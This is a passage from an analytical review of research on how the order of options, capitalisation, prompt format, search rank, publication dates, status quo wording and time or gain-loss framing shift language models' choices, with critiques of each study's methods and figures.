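The measures differ in sensitivity too. Suppose a model takes 52% of its songs from the first half of the list and 48% from the second, the same imbalance that people showed with product pairs. Each early position would then receive on average 2.17% of the choices and each late position 2.00%, a difference that is hard to see in a chart with 48 bars. A model can also spread its choices evenly across positions and still have a high flip rate.

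Cherep and colleagues also had six of their models choose among three products. Listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 points, and the effect was significant for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the six had leaned towards the first product in the original pairs, so even one extra option may change the direction of a model's bias. But this test used only 20 sets of products and no people, and neither study tried lists of between three and 48 options. The two studies therefore can't show how much list length and the other differences each contributed. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data only as a qualitative benchmark and say that a matched human experiment is needed.

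### Survey questions

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, so it matters whether the models react to the form of a question as people do. Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in a way known to change people's answers, such as the order of the options, and others in a way that does not, such as a typing error. A model that reproduces human biases should therefore change its answers in the same direction as people when the options are reordered, but not when a typing error is added.

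The models generally failed this test. Some models' answers shifted in the opposite direction to people's, and some changed because of typing errors. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that training on human feedback made models less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't.

Later studies found large order effects in a consistent direction. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on World Values Survey questions, with the wording or answer options changed in ten ways. All nine models showed recency. In *QSTN* (2025), a later paper from the same group, Llama 3.1 8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. That ratio is hard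 to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could describe a rise from 0.1% to 2% or from 4% to 80%. Larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, gave more stable answers.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* studied two ways of making a model answer as a member of a demographic group: describing the group in the prompt, and using OpinionGPT, a model adapted to represent different groups. Reversing the order of the answer options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly one step on a five-point scale. In every group, the answers moved towards the options at the end of the list. To balance this out, the researchers used each order for half of the responses.

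Whether this recency is human-like depends on the human survey used for comparison. Recency is common when interviewers read options aloud. But a model receives the options as text, and Krosnick and Alwin predicted and found primacy in people choosing from a list. To claim a match, researchers should give people the same questions in the same written form.

People tend to agree with a statement or answer "yes" regardless of its content, a bias called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested models for this bias in English, German and Polish, using 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, with wordings such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". In English, the models showed the opposite bias, leaning towards "no". Braun concludes that models are poorly suited to simulating survey responses. However, the questions were classification tasks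 rather than requests for opinions, so the result may not fully apply to opinion polls.

### Effect, direction and cause

Order effects in models are well established. They appear in both the matched product pairs and the reversed survey scales, although the effects on the original product pairs are uncertain and most models had little position bias with 48 song titles.

The claim that these effects run in the same direction in models as in people has much less support. People favour early items in some settings and late items in others, so a model that favours either will match some human result. A fair comparison therefore needs the same task in the same form. On the original product pairs, nine models favoured the first product, as people did, and eight favoured the second, but the human effect was too small and uncertain to serve as a standard. With the song titles, two models weakly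 shared people's preference for early positions.

None of these experiments shows that the effects have the same cause in models as in people. If models favoured early options to save effort, as people seem to do, their bias should have been strong with 48 titles and weak with two products, but the results were closer to the opposite. Forgetting is also an unlikely cause, at least in short prompts. In Ok and Lee's experiments, models could repeat the answer options almost perfectly but still did much worse when the passage came after the options. In most models, causal attention is a source of order effects with no obvious equivalent in the explanations for people.

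Order effects are strongest in people with less cognitive sophistication and often stronger in smaller models. This apparent parallel could exist simply because both groups are uncertain of the answer more often, perhaps for different reasons.

Models could also have learned patterns from human writing, for example that writers tend to put the best option first. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents' biases are more likely to come from training data and the rewards used in training than from human-style limits on attention. Imitation would explain why models sometimes resemble people without sharing those limits. It does not easily explain why models lean towards "no" where people lean towards "yes", or why typing errors change models' answers. Testing the imitation explanation would require changing the order of options in the training data and measuring whether the model's preference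 changes with it.

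## Capital letters, headings and other formatting

Writers use capital letters, headings and bold type to show readers what matters. Capitalising one option in a list is a deliberate choice, whereas some option always has to come first. A model trained on human writing could therefore reasonably treat capitals as a sign of importance, so responding to them, like responding to search rank, is not necessarily a mistake.

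### Capitals on the correct answer

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the letter case of prompts for 13 models: seven ordinary language models, two reasoning models and four that also accepted images. In the text tests, they wrote the correct answer within the prompt in one case and the rest of the prompt in another. They tried 15 schemes, including one with everything except the answer in capitals.

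The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In the two middle schemes, the rest of the prompt was in lower case.

| Model | Natural case | Answer in capitals | Answer in aLtErNaTiNg case | All but the answer in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5% | 29.5% | 18.5% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 44.4% | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.5% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 12.9% |
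| Gemma 2 2B | 24.9% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8% | 45.1% | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.1% | 41.7% | 32.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.7% | 61.8% | 52.9% | 51.6% |

Putting the answer in capitals raised accuracy for all seven models, by 2.5 to 15.3 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average gain was 6.7 points, while alternating case lowered accuracy by 11.6. The published ARC percentages imply that the test had only 117 questions, so Qwen 2.5 7B's gain there was just one question. On SQuAD 2.0, where the models write their own answers, capitals added only about one point.

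These gains seem to come from the capitals in particular, rather than from the correct answer looking different from the other text. In the reversed condition, where the correct answer was the only text in lower case, all seven models did worse than with natural case.

### More attention without better answers

Dillitzer and colleagues measured attention using the weights in the model's last layer, taken before the model generated any text. They discarded the weights on system text and special tokens, rescaled the rest to add up to 100%, and recorded the share on the answer.

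For Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over the three tests, this share rose from 4.2% in natural case to 6.3% when the answer was in capitals and 7.0% when it was in alternating case. The paper describes the reversed condition as suppressing attention to the answer, but its tables show little change in most models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share was 4.5%, slightly higher than in natural case.

The results for Mistral 7B show most clearly that accuracy does not always rise and fall with attention. On MMLU-Pro, the answer received 3.7% of the attention in capitals, 3.5% in alternating case and 2.0% in natural case, but accuracy was 45.1% with capitals and only 22.0% with alternating case.

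An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another, whether or not the information is useful. Alternating case can break a word into tokens that carry little of its usual meaning. For example, Llama 3 processes "running" as one token but "RuNnInG" as five. Alternating case also made hidden states in a late layer less similar to their natural-case versions than capitals did. The cosine similarity was 0.34 for alternating case and 0.50 for capitals, where 1 means the same direction.

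Dillitzer and colleagues add that attention weights have a fixed total, so extra attention to the answer leaves less for the rest of the prompt. One attention head, a unit that computes its own set of weights, shifted 18.9 points towards the answer. But the average shift in Qwen 2.5 7B was under three points, and the researchers did not test whether restoring the lost attention would restore accuracy.

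Their programming test is another reason for caution. Capitalising the target text raised Qwen 2.5 7B's pass rate from 11.9% to 17.0%. Writing the whole prompt in lower case also raised it to 17.0%, with almost no change in attention to the target.

### Known answers and different tokens

The accuracy gains do not show that emphasis improves a model's judgement, because the capitals always marked the correct answer, which a user would have to know beforehand. Dillitzer and colleagues chose this design so that errors in locating the answer would not affect their measurements of attention. They did not test how often a model would choose a wrong answer because it was capitalised. An experimenter could test this by capitalising each option in turn, just as Blandfort and colleagues varied which option their sentences favoured.

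In a smaller experiment, Dillitzer and colleagues gave 500 neutral sentences to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked which single word had received its "primary focus", a question with no correct answer. The model named a preselected word 12.6% of the time in natural case, 93.0% when that word was in capitals and 9.0% when all the other words were in capitals instead. A capitalised word is a sensible reply to that question, so the result does not show that a supplier could win the clinic's order by writing "PUMP Y".

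Changing the case also changes the tokens, which makes the attention figures harder to interpret. For example, Llama 3 splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". The paper defines its measure in one place as the average attention over the answer's tokens and in another as the sum. If it is the sum, the figure could rise simply because the answer is split into more tokens.

Dillitzer and colleagues respond that two alternating-case schemes attracted similar attention although one produced many more tokens. This comparison does not address the problem, because the answer was in alternating case in both schemes and the additional tokens came from the surrounding text. A better check used only sentences whose token count stayed the same, and attention to the chosen word still rose by 0.54 points with capitals and 2.35 points with alternating case.

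The number of tokens therefore does not explain the whole effect. The paper also claims that the tokens were unchanged in this check, but that cannot be literally true if their letters changed case. "Pump" and "PUMP" are the same word to a reader, but a model receives them as different tokens and has learned about each from the texts in which it appeared. For a model, a change of letter case is therefore less purely a change of form than a change in the order of two options.

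### Reasoning models and images

Averaged over the three tests, the two reasoning models' attention to the answer shifted by no more than about 0.23 points, and their accuracy mostly changed by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that reasoning filters out the effect of capitals.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 6.8% of the ARC questions correctly in natural case, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B answered 0.9%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. The test probably failed to capture the models' answers, perhaps because it cut off their reasoning, and we can't tell from such low accuracy whether letter case matters. The researchers also measured attention before the models began to reason, so reasoning cannot have reduced the shifts. The reasoning models' shifts were also not clearly smaller in proportion. On ARC, capitals raised the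 answer's share of attention from 0.6% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 6.1% to 8.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

In the image tests, the prompt named an object in a picture, and only the prompt's capitalization changed. Averaged over all the capitalization schemes and four models, the object's share of the attention within the image rose by 1.55 points. Attention to the image as a whole fell by about 12%, as the models drew more on the text. The largest fall was 44%, in Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, when the object's name was in capitals and the rest of the prompt was in alternating case.

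These results do not show that capitalising a name directs a model to the object. The object's share of attention within the image rose slightly more when everything except the name was in capitals (1.44 points on average) than when only the name was (1.29). Dillitzer and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may also be arithmetic, because an object's share can grow when total attention to the image shrinks. They measured attention here, not whether the models identified the object correctly.

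### Separators, labels and wrappers

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied the spacing, separators and casing of prompts without changing their meaning. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats for some models. In a later comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, no format was always best. Format affected both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it affected GPT-4 less.

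Recent tests mostly report smaller differences:

- *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the labels and punctuation of answer options in questions about images. With the separator between options held fixed, Gemma 3 scored between 76.6% and 78.1% under 16 combinations.
- *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compared five ways of marking the segments of a text, as part of its own method for limiting what a model attends to. Accuracy differed between the formats by up to 2.6 points for Gemma 4 31B and 3.7 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

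These ranges are far below 76 points, but they come from a few models and tasks. They also describe accuracy, which can stay at 77% while the model gets different questions right. Measuring how often format changes a choice would require counting the answers that differ between formats and comparing that with how many differ when the same prompt is repeated.

The best format still depends on the model and the task. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested prompt wrappers, the fixed text and markup around a question, in 28 combinations of model and task. A wrapper that separated the parts of the prompt with delimiters performed best most often, but in only 12 of the 28. Prompt length was not the main cause of the differences. The average sensitivity score was 0.391 across all the data and 0.394 when the comparison was limited to prompts of nearly the same length.

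Most of this evidence concerns open-weight models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) explains that companies may process a prompt in undisclosed ways before it reaches a closed model, or route it to one of several models. Outside researchers therefore cannot be sure that a change of format caused a change in the answer.

### The same instruction in a different message

Chat models receive a prompt as a series of messages with different roles. An application's developer writes a system or developer message, and the user writes user messages. When their instructions conflict, the developer's normally take priority. An instruction such as "Answer only with A or B" conflicts with nothing and concerns only the form of the answer, so whether it appears in the developer's message or the user's should not affect which option the model chooses.

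In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how background reading influences decisions. Eight models made 24 everyday organisational choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action, such as whether to check something once more. Before some of the choices, the models read an account of things going wrong or going well elsewhere. Accounts of failure lowered the share of less cautious choices by an average of 25 percentage points, and accounts of success raised it by the same amount.

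The six formats combined two styles of option label with three versions of the prompt, which left out the answer-only instruction, put it at the end of the user's message, or put it in the higher-priority message. On average, the accounts steered the models in the expected direction in all six formats. But the strength of the steering varied with the format, and its direction also varied for some individual models.

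Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu also moved an instruction about content, which told the model to evaluate external information critically. The table shows the average share of less cautious choices across five open-weight models, calculated from the published effects.

| Critical instruction | No account | After an account of failure | After an account of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |
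| In the higher-priority message | 38.1% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| In the user's message | 30.4% | 23.6% | 52.5% |

The instruction had more effect in the user's message than in the higher-priority message, but its position may explain this rather than the message's role. The higher-priority message came before the account, whereas the user's message came after the account and opened with the instruction, directly before the task. To separate the effects of role and position, a test would need to put the instruction at the same point in the prompt under both roles.

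The instruction also did not clearly make the models more critical of what they read. When it was in the user's message, an account of failure lowered the share of less cautious choices by 6.8 points instead of 14.1. But the effect shrank because the models chose more cautiously even without an account, not because they chose less cautiously after reading one.

### Search rank and citations

An AI search tool retrieves web pages, writes an answer and cites some of the pages. Website owners who want citations often compare citation rates for pages at different ranks. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested how much of the difference in these rates comes from position. Search Engine Journal notes that the paper is a preprint, posted on 14 September 2026 without peer review.

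A GPT-5.4 agent answered 129 everyday questions using its own web searches, each of which returned five pages. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank 5. This raw gap of 42.3 points reflects both position and page quality, because a search engine tries to put the most relevant page first.

To test whether a page's position affects its chance of being cited, Selvam and Ghosh found 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. They replayed each saved conversation with the two pages in both orders and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the final answer. They showed the model the pages in order but without rank numbers. Pages were cited 7.9 percentage points more often when placed above their competitor, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate set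 of 56 pairs, the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.4 to +5.4.

Comparing 42.3 with 7.9 is somewhat unfair, because the first figure spans four places and the average swap moved a page only about two. Applying the raw citation rates to the places that the 113 pairs occupied gives an expected gap of about 20 points. This is still more than twice the measured effect of swapping and well outside the second test's confidence interval. Much of the advantage of a high rank therefore seems to come from the pages themselves rather than their position.

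Position may still matter for larger moves. In the first test, the higher place added 30 points in the ten pairs that swapped ranks 1 and 5, but nine such pairs in the second test showed no effect. The first test used rewritten versions of the pages and the second used their original text, which may partly explain the difference.

Data from ChatGPT show a weaker link between position and citation. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.561 and 0.623 for two versions of the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cited page ranked above a randomly chosen uncited one, so 0.5 would mean no relationship. The two versions still cited 24.0% and 19.0% of the pages beyond position 15. The AUCs may also partly reflect differences in quality between the pages.

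### Headings, lists and bold type

In the same replays, Selvam and Ghosh tested two versions of one page from each pair, both with the same facts. One was continuous prose, and the other had headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. The structured version received on average 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The total number of citations did not increase and the competing page lost almost none, so other pages probably lost the citations that the structured version gained.

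For example, two US State Department pages both explained that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the trip. GPT-5.4 cited one of them every time. It never cited the other when that page was in prose, but cited it three times in one replay with headings and four times in the other replay with headings.

It is less clear whether structure helps a page get cited at all. The estimated gain was 4.5 points (confidence interval −1.4 to +10.4). The wording also differed between the two versions, so the headings may not have caused the extra citations. Selvam and Ghosh then ran a test with identical words, adding only line breaks and list markers. The list raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points over all 113 pairs, but in a subset that they ran twice, it lowered the chance by 1.7 points the first time and 8.3 the second.

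Some of this instability is ordinary variation between runs. When GPT-5.4 answered an identical prompt again, it changed whether it cited the page in 15% of cases. A website owner who compares one answer from before adding headings with one from after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the headings.

None of these experiments tested whether bold or italic type changes a choice. Dillitzer and colleagues leave bold type to future work, and the search tool that Selvam and Ghosh used passes on headings and lists but discards typography. The results for capitals may not apply to bold type. In a text prompt, bold usually consists of asterisks around a word, which add tokens but leave the letters unchanged. In a screenshot, bold changes only the word's appearance. A direct test would put each option in bold in turn, in every position, and compare the model's choices with those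 from repeated runs of the plain version.

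## Dates, the status quo and the moment at which a story is told

Search engines often favour pages that look recent, and a small edit can reset a page's "last updated" date. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a newer date also helps a page when a language model ranks the results. They call a preference for newer dates recency bias, which is unrelated to the advantage of the last item in a list.

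### Artificial publication dates

Fang and colleagues used 129 search queries from two public collections, with 100 passages for each query. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 sorted the passages by relevance, ten at a time in overlapping groups. The researchers then added publication dates to each model's ranking, starting with 1926 for the top passage and rising by one year per passage to 2025 for the last. Each model sorted the dated passages again. Each pair of figures in the table gives one figure for each collection.

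| Model | Average move, in places | Top ten newer by, in years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.6 and 3.8 | 3.2 and 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 and 2.3 | 1.3 and 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 and 2.0 | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 and 5.3 | 3.9 and 4.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 and 2.4 | 2.8 and 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.5 and 3.7 | 2.0 and 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.9 and 2.3 | 0.8 and 1.5 |

One passage moved 95 places. But these shifts don't show a preference for new dates, because the passages originally in the top ten had the ten oldest dates. Any passage that entered the top ten had to be newer than the one it replaced. If the passages at ranks 10 and 20 swapped places for no reason, the top ten would become a year newer on average.

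Fang and colleagues also found that the bottom of the list became older while the middle hardly changed, which they compare to a seesaw. Random reshuffling would produce the same pattern. To rule it out, they would have needed a second ranking without dates, or with the same date on every passage. The effect was also small compared with what was possible, since completely reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer.

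Fang and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence. They asked four open-weight models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. Llama 3 8B switched to the passage dated 2025 in 25.2% of pairs, Llama 3 70B in 21.0%, Qwen 2.5 7B in 12.1% and Qwen 2.5 72B in 8.9%.

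The passage the model had chosen always got the old date, so some of these switches may have come from the added text rather than the dates. Running the same pairs with the dates swapped would show how many. All four models switched least often when both passages were irrelevant to the query. Llama 3 70B switched 11.3% of the time for irrelevant passages and 29.6% for highly relevant ones. Perhaps dates affect a model's choice more when a passage looks like a usable answer.

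Whether the switches are mistakes depends on the query. A newer passage is more likely to be right about the current price of an infusion pump, but not about how a pump works. Fang and colleagues used artificial dates and asked the models only about relevance, but didn't tell them that the dates meant nothing. They also didn't report separate results for queries where freshness matters. Their experiments therefore suggest that dates influence these models, but not that the models use them unreasonably.

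### Continuing or changing course

A policy can have the same effects whether it is new or already in force. Seth Wynes and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested whether this difference changes models' advice on climate questions. The team collected 54,888 answers to 7,548 questions, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026). Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يؤثر في قراراتك.. دراسة تكشف انحيازا خفيا* reports that the team used 11 models and put each question to at least six of them, which fits the average of 7.3 answers per question.

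The policy questions involved a tradeoff between lower emissions and another goal, such as biodiversity or consumer freedom. In one version, the choice was whether to implement a new policy that would reduce emissions but harm a threatened species. In another, it was whether to repeal an existing policy with the same two effects. Each option was the status quo in some versions, so a general preference for or against climate policy can't explain the result.

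The models favoured the existing course whether it helped or harmed the climate. They agreed with an existing plan in 70% of cases and with a new one in 34%. The Russian news report *Учёные обнаружили у ИИ склонность держаться за статус-кво. Даже в климатических решениях* gives a figure of 7.5 as a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of a recommendation divided by the chance of no recommendation, so a rise from 27% to 73% multiplies them by about 7.5. Anthropocene Magazine reports instead that the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the existing course, which makes less sense because 70% is only about twice 34%.

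The 70% and 34% give an odds ratio of only 4.5. The Russian report attributes them to a single policy scenario, whereas Sky News Arabia applies them to the policy questions in general. If they come from one scenario, they need not match the overall ratio.

A tendency to answer "no" could produce part of this effect, because "no" preserves the status quo whether the question is about implementing a policy or repealing one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded so that the same choice required a "yes". But if agreeing with a plan meant answering "yes" in both versions, this tendency would have lowered both percentages and could not easily explain the gap between 70% and 34%.

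PsyPost also reports that the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. This may be omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action. *CogBias* (2026) distinguishes it from status quo bias and credits Ritov and Baron (1992) with separating the two experimentally. The two biases usually favour the same answer, because keeping things as they are rarely takes action. They would favour different answers if a supply contract lapsed unless the clinic renewed it, because the clinic would have to act to keep its current supplier.

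### What the status quo implies

Even without these two tendencies, the words "existing" and "new" would carry information relevant to the choice, since an existing policy has a record and replacing it has costs. Alternating which option is the status quo does not remove these considerations, because they apply to whichever option is in force.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 experiments on people gave status quo bias its name. In one question, participants imagined inheriting money and chose how to invest it. In some versions the money was already in one of the investments, and participants read that the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. They still tended to favour the investment they had inherited. Those costs therefore can't explain the preference, but participants could still have assumed that the relative who left them the money had chosen well.

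*Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, is a closer human parallel to the Waterloo questions. A large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put cycling and walking ahead of driving. People who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than people who read that it was already in place. Whether the layout was described as planned or in place had a larger estimated effect on ratings than being a cyclist or a regular driver. A related paper by Andersson, Timmons and colleagues covers four experiments of this kind.

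A planned layout also implies roadworks and some doubt about the outcome, so these respondents may have been reasoning from the description as well. Their ratings can't show whether people have a stronger status quo bias than models, because the Waterloo study measured recommendations and asked about different policies.

The Waterloo team's consumer questions are less like a test of invariance. Models were four times more likely to recommend an electric car to someone who said they had owned one before, but such a person may have a charger at home and presumably knows whether an electric car suits them. The models also recommended electric cars more often to users from regions where these are common, though in almost every region they did so less often than people there choose them.

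Wynes suggests that users ask a model for the arguments for doing something new. Sky News Arabia notes that nobody has shown that this removes the bias. The researchers don't recommend removing the bias completely, since caution about change is sometimes good advice.

### Near and distant consequences

A writer can also describe an option by its short-term or its long-term effects. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing Matters* with FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 two-option decisions. The decisions are moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between a person's roles, such as employee and parent.

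The benchmark rewrites scenarios in three ways. "Value-tinted narration" retells the scenario so that it appeals to a particular value, such as care for others or free expression. "Narrative vividness" makes an option more concrete. "Temporal slice" describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term. Despite its name, it does not change the moment from which the story is told, so it can't show whether a model would decide differently if the narrator described the dilemma after the event instead of before it.

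Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model preferred. They then gave that option the long-term wording and the other the short-term wording. As a baseline, they paraphrased the text without changing its framing. They counted the majority answer across several samples as the model's decision, and swapped the option labels to reduce position bias. The table shows how often the decision changed with the time wording and, in brackets, with a paraphrase.

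| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 11.5% (15.5%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 26.1% (13.3%) |
| Medical triage | 78.8% (42.2%) | 56.0% (12.5%) | 55.2% (23.5%) |
| Supreme Court cases | 23.6% (21.0%) | 23.1% (18.2%) | 27.2% (19.8%) |
| Role conflicts | 23.0% (22.2%) | 14.5% (22.2%) | 53.2% (29.0%) |
| Average | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |

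Paraphrasing alone produced much of the apparent effect of the time wording. On average, the share of decisions that changed was only about seven percentage points higher with the time wording than with a paraphrase in Llama and Mistral, and 18 points higher in Qwen. In Llama and Mistral, almost all of the difference came from medical triage.

In a stricter count, Hwang and colleagues included only flips in which at least 15 percentage points of probability moved from one option to the other. The time wording changed 21.6% of Mistral's decisions by this count and the paraphrases changed 11.4%, so the gap grew from seven points to ten. For Qwen, the figures were 21.7% and 15.6%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to six. Much of the time wording's extra effect on Qwen therefore came from small shifts in nearly tied decisions.

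Value-tinted narration had a stronger effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for its paraphrases. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than its paraphrases did. Hwang and colleagues and the related abstract *FRAGILE* both give an average flip rate of 28.6% across all the framings. This average equals the overall figure for Llama alone and includes changes that paraphrasing alone would have caused.

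### Do the rewritten options state the same facts?

Hwang and colleagues had a language model check whether the rewritten versions preserved the facts, and its scores agreed fairly well with human judges' scores. Even so, one of their examples is doubtful, because it changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out that the ideology is harmful.

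The time wording may also give the model a good reason to change its choice. Suppose the clinic's model prefers pump X, and is then told in the new prompt that pump X will save staff time in the long run and pump Y will save it right now. A clinic with a staff shortage this week has a good reason to choose Y. This problem is worst in medical triage, where the model has to judge urgency and where the wording had its largest effect. The paraphrase baseline shows that rewording alone doesn't explain the whole effect, but it can't show that the time wording adds no information.

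*FRAGILE* reports that the flips consistently followed the framing's intended direction. With two options, any flip had to go in that direction, because the framing always favoured the option the model had rejected. A more informative test would also give the short-term wording to the preferred option and measure whether the model then chose it more often.

Hwang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into the words it would predict. With the time wording, Mistral's hidden states decoded to words such as "immediate" and "instantly". The researchers take this as a sign that the wording activates a sense of urgency. But the prompts contained phrases such as "right now", so related words would probably appear in the hidden states even if they had no influence on the decision.

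### Steadying the decision with values

Hwang and colleagues also propose a remedy called VALIGN, based on the idea that people with settled values are harder to sway. It starts with a system prompt telling the model to step back from urgency and vividness and follow its core values. With this prompt in place, they ask the model which values guide its decisions and turn the resulting hidden state into a direction, *w*. They also find the four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which hidden states vary most when only the time wording or vividness changes.

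During a decision, VALIGN changes the last token's hidden state *h* at one layer in two steps:

*h*\* = *h* + *αw*

*h*′ = *h*\* − Σ (*h*\* · *vᵢ*) *vᵢ*

The first line moves the state towards the model's stated values, with *α* setting the strength. The second removes the part of the result that lies along the four sensitive directions.

With VALIGN, the flip rate for time wording fell from 30.2% to 13.3% in Llama, from 23.0% to 16.8% in Mistral and from 37.9% to 19.5% in Qwen. The new rates for Mistral and Qwen are close to their flip rates for paraphrases without VALIGN, while Llama's is ten points below its own. VALIGN therefore seems to make Llama less sensitive to rewording in general, which isn't necessarily an improvement, as the dummy model in Feng's test showed.

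The stated values may matter less in VALIGN than its name suggests. When Hwang and colleagues left out the step that adds *w*, Llama's flip rate for time wording was 12.5%, slightly lower than with the full method. The rate rose to 45.6% without the step that removes the sensitive directions, well above the rate with no remedy. It rose to 39.0% without the system prompt. However, *FRAGILE* found that a prompt that appeals to values does not reliably reduce framing effects when used alone.

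When given a simpler instruction to evaluate the options objectively, the three models changed more of their decisions, 51% to 53% on average across all the framings. Mistral's flip rate for vivid wording rose from 8.6% to 48.7%, although vividness had previously affected its choices no more than a paraphrase did. These rates are close to the 50% expected of an indifferent model, so the instruction may have made the choices almost arbitrary rather than more sensitive to framing.

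## The same outcome worded as a gain or a loss

The best-known test of equivalent wording is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of about 150 students read the outcomes as lives saved, and another group of the same size read them as deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
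|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is | 28% |
| Loss | 400 people die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do | 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, which have equal expected outcomes because a one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Yet the share choosing the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower with the loss wording.

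Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had proposed in 1979, explains this in two steps. First, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and the wording sets that point. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies, and "die" one at which everyone lives. Second, each further life gained or lost adds less value than the one before. Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of lives:

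gain wording: √200 = 14.1 for the sure programme, ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 for the gamble

loss wording: −√400 = −20 for the sure programme, −⅔ × √600 = −16.3 for the gamble

The sure programme has the higher value in the gain version, and the gamble does in the loss version. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights and gives losses more weight than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Loss aversion can't cause the reversal here, because it multiplies the values of both options in the loss version by the same factor.

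The framing effect in humans is usually much smaller than 50 percentage points. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. For choices near 50%, that is a framing gap of roughly 12 points.

One objection is that the two versions may not mean the same thing. A listener can take "200 people saved" to mean "at least 200", and "400 people die" to mean "at least 400". The sure programme is then better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so it is sensible to switch between them. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel reported that most participants read the numbers this way, and that the effect disappeared when the text made clear that the numbers were exact. Chick, Reyna and Corbin disputed this in 2016, after finding that the effect persisted despite such clarification.

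### Six models and four problems

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models in November 2026 on four problems with the same structure. Each problem put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option saved one third for certain, and the risky option saved everything or nothing. For the people and the equipment, the risky option had a one in three chance of saving everything, so both options had the same expected outcome. For the money and the forest, that chance was "between 10% and 50%". At the midpoint of 30%, the risky option's expected outcome is slightly worse than the safe option's.

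In the original set, the problems about an outbreak and a reserve fund used gain wording, while those about a storm and a wildfire used loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand, both at Penn State University, added a version of each problem with the opposite wording, so that an effect of topic could not be mistaken for an effect of framing. They also randomised whether the safe option was A or B.

Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or none. The cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who was affected. The models made 11,519 choices in all. The table gives the main comparison, which excludes paraphrased versions.

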